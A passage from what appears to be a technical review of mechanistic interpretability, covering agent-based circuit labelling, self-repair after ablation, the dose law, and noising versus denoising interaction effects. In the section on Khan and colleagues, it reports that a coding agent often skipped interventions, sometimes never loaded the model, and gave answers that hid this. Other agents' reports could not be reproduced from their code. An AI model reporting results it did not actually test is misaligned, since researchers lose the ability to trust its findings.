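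$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A silhouette score then rates the grouping. For each head it compares *a*, the average distance to the rest of its own group, with *b*, the average distance to the nearest other group:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

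A head scores 0.5 if it is twice as far from the nearest other group as from its own, and below zero if it is closer to another group than to its own.

Across five tasks, average silhouette scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.21 for the published groups, −0.28 to −0.18 for random groups, −0.13 to 0.07 for the agent's groups, and −0.09 to 0.02 for the one-shot system's groups. On four of the tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published ones, but on IOI in Pythia-160M the two were practically unrelated.

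The test covers only attention heads, and it can't be used on Greater-Than, whose heads are all in one group. It scores the grouping, not the descriptions, so exchanging the descriptions of two groups wouldn't change the score. Two heads with little influence on the task will look interchangeable whatever they do, since swapping them changes little. Heads in different layers may fail the test despite having the same role if they take their input in different forms. Even the published groups score close to zero on one task, so the score is more useful for choosing between several runs of an agent than for deciding whether to accept any one of them.

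### Later models on circuits with known roles

Memory is less of a problem if the circuits are obscure and their components' roles are known by construction. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting. They left out IOI. Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role and tests it by intervention, with up to three attempts. It then gives each component a description and one of five role tags, and infers what the whole circuit does.

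They also ran it on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. Here they worked out reference roles for ten components themselves, and three people rated the agent's descriptions.

| Model | Correct tags | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code that ran | Correct in Llama (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1 |
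| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | not tested |

The tag scores are inflated because one tag applies to 72 of the 163 components, so always choosing it would score 44%. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best models earned a little under 60% of the marks on them.

The three stronger models almost always proposed hypotheses that fitted what they had observed, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but nearly half of its code calls failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the hypothesis. Better tools could fix many of the coding errors, which included mismatched array shapes and misused library functions, but an experiment that runs without testing the hypothesis is harder to notice than code that fails.

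Gemini gave the best descriptions of components in the small transformers but got seven of ten wrong in Llama. It often treated components whose output correlated with the answer as causes of the answer, although intervening on them had little effect. Describing small constructed circuits well evidently doesn't guarantee describing a naturally trained model well.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the small circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent that ran on the same Claude model as HyVE but without its fixed procedure. Its accuracy at identifying the task was 77%, the same as HyVE's. But it intervened on the model under study in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded that model and worked from the example inputs and outputs. As in the comparison with the one-shot baseline, it was impossible to tell from the final answers whether any experiments had been run.

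### Assigning roles during the search

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *S3martCirc*, take the language model out of the labelling and replace the open-ended description with a formula. Their method learns three numbers for each attention head and MLP neuron: the probabilities that it is unimportant, that it passes information on, and that it transforms information. Training alternates between finding the important components and assigning their roles. The role depends on how much a component changes the pattern of similarities between tokens:

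$$\text{FI}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert \text{Sim}(X)-\text{Sim}(Y)\rVert}{\lVert \text{Sim}(X)\rVert}$$

*X* and *Y* are the component's input and output at all token positions, and Sim is the table of cosine similarities between every pair of different positions. The training objective weighs FI against 1/FI, so a component counts as "functional" if its FI is above 1 and "passthrough" if its FI is below 1.

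In GPT-2, removing the circuit that S3martCirc found for acronyms reduced accuracy by 97.5%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary activation patching. S3martCirc's circuits were larger, with about 60 components against 35, but removing random sets of 60 had no effect. When the researchers finished the search before assigning roles, the drop was only 4.3%, which suggests that the roles help the search. A large drop shows that the model depends on these components, but removing components it depends on for almost any text would also cause a large drop.

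The roles give little information about what a component does. Zheng and colleagues label both name movers and negative name movers functional, though name movers raise the right answer's logit and negative name movers lower it. They also label both previous-token heads and S-inhibition heads passthrough. It is debatable whether name movers transform anything, since Wang and colleagues identified them by how reliably they copy. The formula is even cruder for MLP neurons, because a neuron outputs a single number per token and the cosine similarity of two single numbers depends only on their signs.

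S3martCirc recovered four of the eight heads in the published acronym circuit. It labelled one of them passthrough and another functional, although earlier work had found that each could play either role, depending on the intervention. Zheng and colleagues reply that the label describes a head's dominant contribution. They acknowledge that the two roles are deliberately coarse and that a component's label can change with the task.

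### From labelling to checking

Labelling has become very cheap. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini group the nodes of attribution graphs, circuit diagrams made of learned features instead of whole heads. This can take a person one or two hours per graph, while using the model cost between 5 and 60 cents. On 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the model found a group for the intermediate step (here, Texas) 97 times. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

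Its groups also scored about as well as human ones or better when another language model tried to match group descriptions to their members. Similarly, *Automating interpretability with agents*, a study of descriptions for single features, found that human experts scored below both an agent and a simpler automatic method. These scores measure whether a language model can use a description to recognise examples, and a vague or incomplete description can be good enough for that, so the experts' lower scores don't necessarily mean their descriptions were worse.

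The reports that agents write need checking too. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had an agent rerun the code behind other agents' interpretability research, and much of it failed to run. In one project on acronyms, the report named a metric for evaluating the circuit, but a reader couldn't reconstruct the evaluation from the code.

People therefore still do much of the work, but at a later stage. Haklay and colleagues had to run new experiments to find out whether the agent or the published label was right about a head. Khan and colleagues needed human raters to validate their automatic judges, and they advise keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible for human review. Patel and colleagues had their system annotate 1,000 graphs and a second model pick the ten most promising. They then read those ten themselves and found two interesting.

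## Why do other components change when one is removed?

Wang and colleagues found the problem when they checked the IOI circuit for name movers they had missed. Name movers are the heads that copy "Mary" to the output. When they mean-ablated all three known ones, the logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4, even though the model should have lost most of its ability to do the task.

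The remaining heads had changed in two ways. Heads that normally contribute little, including the eight backup name movers, now supplied most of the logit difference. The two negative name movers, which normally lower the logit of "Mary", lowered it less, and one of them (head 7 in layer 10) even helped. The final logit difference doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Wang and colleagues didn't know why other components change when one is removed. They suggested dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, as a possible reason. A model trained this way has to work with parts missing, so it might learn backup components.

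### The Hydra effect and copy suppression

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. When they removed a whole attention layer while the model recalled facts, another attention layer partly compensated. They also found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the token the model favours most, even when nothing has been removed. Both effects occurred in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

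*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explains part of the change in the negative name movers. Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small lowers the logit of a token that earlier layers already predict, if that token also appears earlier in the text. The head's query encodes the predicted token, so the head attends to the place where the token occurred, and its output then lowers the token's logit. On IOI, the name movers make "Mary" the top prediction, and the head suppresses it.

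Without the name movers, "Mary" is no longer such a clear favourite, so the head attends about equally to the two names instead of singling out "Mary". This could also explain why the head began to help, since it would raise the logit difference if it now suppressed "John" slightly more than "Mary". On this account, no component has to detect any damage, because the head applies the same rule as before to a different input.

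### Measuring self-repair on ordinary text

IOI sentences are a narrow test, and removing a whole layer is a large intervention. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed single attention heads while the models read general text. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token, and *DE* is the head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to that logit. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, and a researcher replaces its output with one from unrelated text that adds nothing. The direct effect changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which is the amount the rest of the network has restored.

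The measure suits heads that write directly to the output, like the name movers. It is less useful for S-inhibition heads, which mostly work by changing where later heads attend and have little direct effect for other components to compensate for.

Rushing and Nanda tested GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models of up to seven billion parameters. For each head, they examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers were self-repaired, whereas removing heads in early layers more often made later components perform worse. Repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the repair more than offset the removal, so the model did better without the head. For some heads, a large direct effect didn't correspond to a larger loss. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation, and described two mechanisms.

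### Repair by normalisation

Some of the self-repaired heads were in the last layer of Pythia-1B. Attention and MLP run in parallel in each Pythia layer, so no other head or MLP receives the last attention layer's output. But before computing the logits, the model applies layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length, and this number changes when a head is removed.

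If *S* is this number in the intact model and *S′* the number after the ablation, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

For example, a correct token might have a logit of 15, and a head might have a direct effect of 0.5 on it. If removing the head shortens the stream so that *S*/*S′* is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21, less than half of the head's direct effect, even though the ratio is only 2% above 1.

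Removing a head that strongly supports the right token tends to shorten the residual stream, because the head's output usually points in a similar direction to the outputs of other components that support that token. Replacing the head's output with one from unrelated text doesn't restore the lost length. For one head in Pythia-160M, the stream became shorter on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

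Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this as a rough figure because they had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average.

### Anti-erasure neurons

The other mechanism resembles copy suppression but takes place in MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron, reacting to the head, subtracts 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only 0.3 although the head's direct effect was 1.0. The difference of 0.7 counts as self-repair, even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda call the subtraction erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure.

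A few neurons can restore much of a removed head's direct effect. In one test on Llama-7B, the single most active of the last MLP layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the most active neurons varied from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly in both directions, so a short list of anti-erasure neurons describes only part of the layer's response.

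### Repair inside an attention head

Self-repair can even happen within a single head. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head that divides its attention between three positions with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The values at those positions are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If a researcher removes the attention score for either of the first two positions, the softmax moves its weight to the other, and the output is still 1. The output changes only if the researcher removes both scores, because the weight then goes to the third position, whose value is 0.

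This affects any experiment that alters where a head attends, such as patching its queries or keys. It also affects gradient methods. The slope of the model's output *z* with respect to the attention score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k s_k g_k\Big)$$

where $s_k$ is the attention weight on position *k* and $g_k$ is the slope of the output with respect to that weight. In the example, the values 1, 1 and 0 can stand for the slopes. The sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which cancels $g_1 = 1$ exactly, so the first score appears to have no influence. The same happens whenever all the positions that a head attends to contribute equally. (The saturated attention that Kramár and colleagues corrected for is a different problem, in which a single weight is close to 1.)

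Edin and colleagues compared the effect of removing the two largest attention scores at once with the sum of the effects of removing each separately. They measured the change only at the head itself, so that later components couldn't affect the result. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum, which indicates repair.

Their method, GIM, changes only the backward pass. It recomputes the softmax with a higher temperature, which spreads the attention weights more evenly, and holds the normalisation factor fixed. It also divides gradients by two where two variables are multiplied. GIM identified important input tokens more faithfully than other gradient methods in most combinations of seven models and six datasets. For internal components, it did best in early layers, while integrated gradients did slightly better in later ones. Edin and colleagues caution that the higher temperature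 changes gradients in several ways, so they can't attribute the improvement specifically to correcting for self-repair.

### How much of the signal does an ablation remove?

Nearly all earlier accounts of self-repair were based on removing a component completely. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that complete removal hides a simpler pattern. They varied how much of a component's signal they removed, and they propose a single explanation for how later heads and neurons respond.

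Four instruction-tuned models of seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, classified statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two MLP neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for a little over half of the effect on the verdict.

They express any value *v* that a researcher gives to a core neuron as a dose:

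$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

Here *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two prompts, and Δ is its counterfactual activation minus its clean one. The dose is +1 at the clean activation and −1 at the counterfactual one. At 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the true statement from the false one. A dose between 0 and 1 is the share of the signal that remains, and a negative dose reverses the signal.

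Zero, mean and resample ablation are all meant to remove a neuron's information, but they can affect its signal quite differently. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on the clean prompt and 2 on the counterfactual, so *m* is 4 and Δ is −4. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles it. If the neuron's average over the dataset is 5, mean ablation gives a dose of +0.5, which leaves half of the signal in place. Resample ablation can leave the signal almost unchanged or reverse it, depending on whether the other prompt is a true or a false statement.

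These differences are large in practice. In the true-or-false data, mean ablation sometimes produced a dose as large as 5.1 in either direction, because dividing by Δ gives a large number when the two activations are close. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation of two IOI name movers gave a typical dose near 0, but for one of them the dose fell outside the range −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs.

### The dose law

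With the core held at a chosen dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what later components contributed:

1. They ran the model on the clean prompt and recorded the margin by which it preferred the right verdict.
2. They ran the partner prompt with the core at the mirror-image dose and saved the activation of one later component.
3. They returned to the clean prompt with the core still at the chosen dose, patched in the saved activation, and recorded how much of the margin was lost.

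The lost margin is the component's contribution *E*. A positive value means that the component supports the right verdict in that state of the model, and a negative value means that it opposes it. Between doses of +1 and −1, the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

At a dose of 0 the core carries no information about the verdict, so "own" is what the component contributes from other sources. The slope γ measures how the component responds to the core. If γ is positive, the component passes on the core's signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a relay. If γ is negative, it works against the signal, and they call it a counterweight.

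One neuron in the last layer of Mistral has an own value of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. In the intact model, it contributes −0.39 − 0.40 = −0.79, which counts against the right verdict. Its contribution is −0.39 when the core's signal is removed and about zero at the full counterfactual dose. The slope is the same throughout, including close to the intact model. A researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models would see the contribution rise and might mistake this for the neuron compensating for the ablation.

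Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions that the core can influence. Most were single neurons, and the rest were parts of attention heads or combinations of neurons. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold for other components, because the researchers chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong".

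A nonzero slope doesn't prove that the response is a straight line, so Ahmad and colleagues also fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict contributions at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a component's range. Interpolating between the nearest measured doses was more accurate, and so was a curve. The response is gradual, and the law is a useful approximation to it, but beyond −1 the contributions level off and the law no longer holds.

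Ahmad and colleagues checked one neuron each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen and found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. Normalisation multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it can't turn opposition into support, yet all three neurons made that change once the researchers had reversed the core's signal strongly enough. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. They deleted a head's contribution, which tends to shorten the residual stream, whereas the dose experiment replaces one signal with another and can even lengthen the stream.

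The weights also gave some indication of which components would respond. In each model, the slope tended to be steeper when the direction a core neuron writes in more closely matched the direction a later component reads from. The match didn't indicate whether the component was a counterweight or a relay.

All of these measurements come from one task and one token position, where the model outputs its verdict. Nobody has yet shown that the law holds for longer answers.

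### The dose law on the IOI circuit

Ahmad and colleagues also returned to the case that started this research, in GPT-2 small. They used two of the three name movers as the core and looked at the heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled, plus one more. Ten of these heads are in later layers, where the core can influence them. Seven of the ten fitted the law, all as counterweights.

Head 7 in layer 10, the copy-suppression head, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next steepest. The other negative name mover had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers also held the copy-suppression head at the chosen dose. This suggests that much of the core's influence on the other negative name mover passed through the copy-suppression head.

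The remaining two heads had slopes too close to zero to count. Both are among the four backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found to closely resemble name movers. A third had a small slope, and the fourth is in the same layer as the core, so the core can't affect it. The experiment therefore explains the negative name mover much better than it explains the heads that look most like real backups. It also left the third name mover in place, while Wang and colleagues removed all three. The count of seven also depends on the method, since all ten heads passed when the researchers used a different reference value.

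### Recruited backups or standing opposition

One explanation of self-repair is that some components are backups, which do little in the intact model but take over when an earlier component is removed. Ahmad and colleagues favour another explanation, in which the later component already suppresses the signal in the intact model, so removing the signal also removes the suppression.

Comparing the intact model with full removal can't distinguish the two. The numbers below are invented. In this example, the backup switches on only after more than half of the signal is removed.

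| Share of the signal left | Contribution of a recruited backup | Contribution of a standing counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | −0.8 |
| Half | 0 | −0.6 |
| None | +0.4 | −0.4 |

Full removal raises the contributions of both the backup and the counterweight by 0.4. When the signal is halved, the backup's contribution stays the same, while the counterweight's rises by 0.2. The gradual responses in the dose experiment are therefore evidence against backups that switch on suddenly.

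They don't rule out backups that take over gradually. Another neuron in Mistral has an own value of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and about 0.095 when the core's signal is gone. By Ahmad and colleagues' definition, it is a counterweight because its slope is negative, and they would say that its opposition to the core normally cancels what it contributes from other sources. We could just as naturally call it a backup whose help grows as the core's signal weakens, so the disagreement is partly about what to call the same linear relationship.

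Rushing and Nanda suggest that gradual backups could arise without a dedicated repair mechanism. If each layer refines the prediction it receives by reducing the remaining error, later heads will do more whenever an earlier one has done less. They present this as a hypothesis and offer some evidence for it, such as similar heads appearing in several layers.

### How repair divides up in other models

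Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both kinds of change on IOI prompts in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and several sizes of Pythia and OPT (a family of models from Meta). They removed retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit much as name movers do. Then they divided up the result:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

*D* is the direct contribution lost with the retrieval heads, and *H* is how far the logit difference actually falls. *R* is the release of copy suppression, *B* is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and *N* is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from released suppression and 0.51 from the other heads and MLP layers. With twenty or more heads removed, these other components contributed at least twice as much as the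 release.

For Pythia, they adjusted the ablation so that every model lost about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. All values below are in logits, and the last column equals the loss minus the four kinds of repair.

| Pythia model | Loss (*D*) | Released suppression (*R*) | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalisation (*N*) | Fall in output (*H*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
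| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smallest models fully repaired the damage, and their output improved slightly. The repair came mostly from reduced suppression in the smallest model and from other heads in the next two. In the three largest models, more than half of the damage reached the output.

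In the intact models, the suppression heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1 logits at 410M and 0.2 at 12B, so the 12B model has less suppression to release. Gupta and colleagues suspect that smaller models need more suppression because their middle layers favour the right name too strongly. In the four smaller models, the logit difference peaked before the last layer and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the end. This fits their explanation, but they haven't tested it by intervening during training.

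Other heads can respond even when their net change is small. In the 12B model, the net change was 0.07 logits, but when the researchers held 34 of the responding heads at their original outputs, the model lost another 0.30 logits. Helpful and harmful changes may partly cancel in the net figure.

Another experiment suggests that released suppression and backup depend on different signals. The researchers kept the retrieval heads active but removed their output from the input to selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads still suppressed less, as they would if they read the retrieved name directly. The backup heads hardly responded, or contributed slightly less. They seem to react to some wider change that occurs when the retrieval heads are missing. This result doesn't fit well with the idea that every component reads the missing signal directly and opposes it.

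The category of "other heads and MLP layers" still mixes two effects. Gupta and colleagues classified only two heads per Pythia model as suppressors in this comparison, so *B* includes both neurons that erase less and heads that start copying names. Their figures therefore don't cleanly separate reduced suppression from added support.

Repair also occurs when heads are compressed rather than ablated. When the researchers stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. In both Pythia and OPT, more of the loss reached the output in the largest model than in the smallest. All of these experiments used IOI prompts, so the trend with size may not apply to other tasks.

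### What a small effect means

The name movers do most of the copying in the intact model, but removing them caused only a 5% drop on IOI. A small effect after removal therefore doesn't show that a component is unimportant. In three cases in the Pythia table, a loss of about 0.8 logits didn't reduce the output at all.

Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit discovery as a whole, because finding which components belong in a circuit doesn't require exact effect sizes. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and repair on general text is mostly partial, so the most important ones should still stand out. Components near the cut-off are at greater risk. If the model makes up for the loss of one component more fully than that of another, the researcher may leave out the one that contributes more. Important components can also be missed on a narrow set of prompts, where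 repair is sometimes complete. Rushing and Nanda advise holding the normalisation factor fixed and avoiding zero ablation. This removes some of the repair, but later heads and neurons still respond to the ablation.

Edin and colleagues use an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to argue that a component can deserve credit even if the model manages without it. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Removing one soldier wouldn't have saved the prisoner, but both are responsible for the death. By this reasoning, a name mover deserves credit for the copying it does in the intact model even if others can replace it. A component that only starts to contribute after the removal deserves none, because it played no part in the original answer.

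That rule works for explaining how the model produced a particular answer. For someone who wants to disable the behaviour, the 5% drop is the relevant result, because it shows that removing the three name movers isn't enough.

Self-repair also complicates comparisons between models. The retrieval heads made about the same direct contribution in Pythia-12B and Pythia-410M, but removing it lowered the logit difference by 0.58 in Pythia-12B and raised it by 0.07 in Pythia-410M. A researcher who saw only these two changes might conclude that the heads matter only in the larger model.

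## What does a patching score contain besides the component's own effect?

Self-repair is one case of a wider problem. When a researcher patches a component, the change in output depends partly on that component and partly on what the rest of the model is computing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that denoising measures the component's own effect, while noising measures that effect plus an interaction between the component and the rest of the model.

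### Four runs

Let *a* be the clean prompt, *a′* the counterfactual prompt, *M* the component and *Y* the metric, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The definitions need four runs. The values below are invented, and three come from the earlier worked example, in which the head scored 1.

| Run | Prompt | Component's output | Notation | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
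| Clean | Clean | Clean | $Y(a)$ | 4 |
| Noising | Clean | Counterfactual | $Y(a, M(a'))$ | 3 |
| Denoising | Counterfactual | Clean | $Y(a', M(a))$ | 2.5 |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | $Y(a')$ | 0 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the gain from denoising the pure indirect effect (PIE) and the loss from noising the natural indirect effect (NIE):

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a') = 2.5 \qquad\qquad \text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) = 1$$

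The difference between them is the interaction effect (INT):

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a') = -1.5$$

A negative INT means the head contributes less when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt, and a positive INT means it contributes more.

Denoising measures the head's own effect because it is equivalent to changing the prompt from counterfactual to clean while letting the change reach the output only through this head. The head takes its clean value, everything alongside it keeps its counterfactual value, and the later layers compute from the mixture. Later heads can read what the head writes and respond to it, so its own effect, as measured by the PIE, includes those responses as well as its direct effect on the output.

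The same four runs can also be used to break down the total difference between the prompts. Leaving the head at its counterfactual value and changing everything else gives the pure direct effect, 3 − 0 = 3. The three parts add up to the total: 2.5 + 3 − 1.5 = 4.

These terms, like patching itself, come from causal mediation analysis. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same formula under the name "mediated interaction". Judea Pearl originally used "natural indirect effect" for what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE, so two papers that report an indirect effect may have measured different things.

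### The path around every component

No single head or MLP layer in a transformer can carry the whole effect, as an intermediate variable might in many other fields. The residual stream continues past every head, together with the outputs of the other heads in the layer. The stream that an MLP layer reads also continues past that layer.

If *h* is the head's output and *r* is everything that bypasses it, the later layers receive *r* + *h*. Noising gives them *r* + *h′*, and denoising gives them *r′* + *h*, where the primes mark counterfactual values. The effect of changing *h* can depend on *r* because the later layers apply softmax, normalisation and the MLPs' nonlinear functions. If they only added and scaled their inputs, the effect would be the same in both cases.

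### OR, AND and addition

To work out the extreme cases by hand, let *M* be the component and *B* its bypass, where both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt.

| | $Y = \min(1, M + B)$ | $Y = M \times B$ | $Y = M + B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (*M* = 1, *B* = 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Noising (*M* = 0, *B* = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising (*M* = 1, *B* = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Counterfactual (*M* = 0, *B* = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
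| PIE | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| NIE | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| INT | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In the first column, either input is enough to produce the output. Noising *M* changes nothing because *B* is still intact, so the noising score is 0 even though the PIE is 1. In the second column, the output requires both inputs. Restoring *M* alone changes nothing, so the entire noising score is interaction. Noising and restoring give the same score only in the third column.

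Heimersheim and Nanda had described the first two cases as OR and AND gates. In their account, two redundant heads form an OR gate, and a "Nobel Peace" circuit contains an AND gate.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses noising and denoising to sort the edges of a circuit. It assigns edges found only by noising to AND gates, edges found only by denoising to OR gates, and edges found by both to an additive group. It tests this on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing one edge of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one edge of an OR gate did little. For additive edges, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

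The OR gates almost always joined edges from heads with the same function, while the AND gates typically joined edges from heads with different functions. This fits the idea that OR gates represent backup. However, how edges are classified depends on the cut-off used in each search. If the noising search keeps more edges than the denoising search, some additive edges will appear only in the noising results and look like parts of AND gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping about the same number of edges in both searches.

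### When the interaction is small

INT depends on how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves the bypass, and how curved the function computed by the later layers is. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes in the component's output and in the bypass. $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs.

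Suppose the residual stream were a single number that starts at 0, and the output were its square. If the component adds 1 and the bypass adds 3, INT is 4² − 1² − 3² + 0² = 6. Halving both changes reduces INT to a quarter of that, 1.5. If the output were instead twice the stream, INT would be 8 − 2 − 6 + 0 = 0, and it would be zero for changes of any size. INT is therefore small when the two prompts produce similar activations or when the later layers are close to affine (a linear function plus a constant).

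The researchers gradually moved the patched outputs of six IOI heads in GPT-2 small from their clean values to counterfactual ones. INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as expected from the formula if the bypass is fixed and the curvature is steady.

To test how much INT affects ranking, they then ranked all attention heads for each task by average NIE and by average PIE. They calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

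| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, ABC prompts | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, ABC prompts | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The lowest correlations may partly reflect chance. Most heads have little influence on any one task, and random differences in how those heads are ranked reduce the correlation, just as disagreements about important heads do.

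Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the prompts are. In the agreement task, for instance, the counterfactual changes one word from singular to plural. But Greater-Than also changes only one token, such as 32 to 01, and its correlation is only about 0.5.

Symmetry may explain part of the pattern. When the names are swapped, both prompts are ordinary IOI prompts, and either could serve as the clean one. Exchanging their roles turns noising into denoising and reverses the sign of the logit difference, so the NIE of a pair in one order equals its PIE in the other. If a dataset contains both orders equally often, the average NIE equals the average PIE, and the average INT is zero even if INT is large for every pair. The same would hold for subject-verb agreement if singular and plural subjects are equally common among the clean prompts. ABC prompts and 01 prompts can't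 exchange roles with their partners. Averaging the absolute value of INT would show how much of the match between NIE and PIE comes from symmetry and how much from small interactions.

INT is often zero in models compiled with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers use these models to test circuit discovery methods because they know the correct circuit. In 99 of 129 such programs, INT was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the same calculation rarely uses both a component and its bypass. A method can therefore do well on these models without having to handle interactions.

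### The heads of the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated all three quantities for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI and ABC prompts. The ranks below are out of 144, with the most helpful head ranked first.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
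| Layer 10, head 10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
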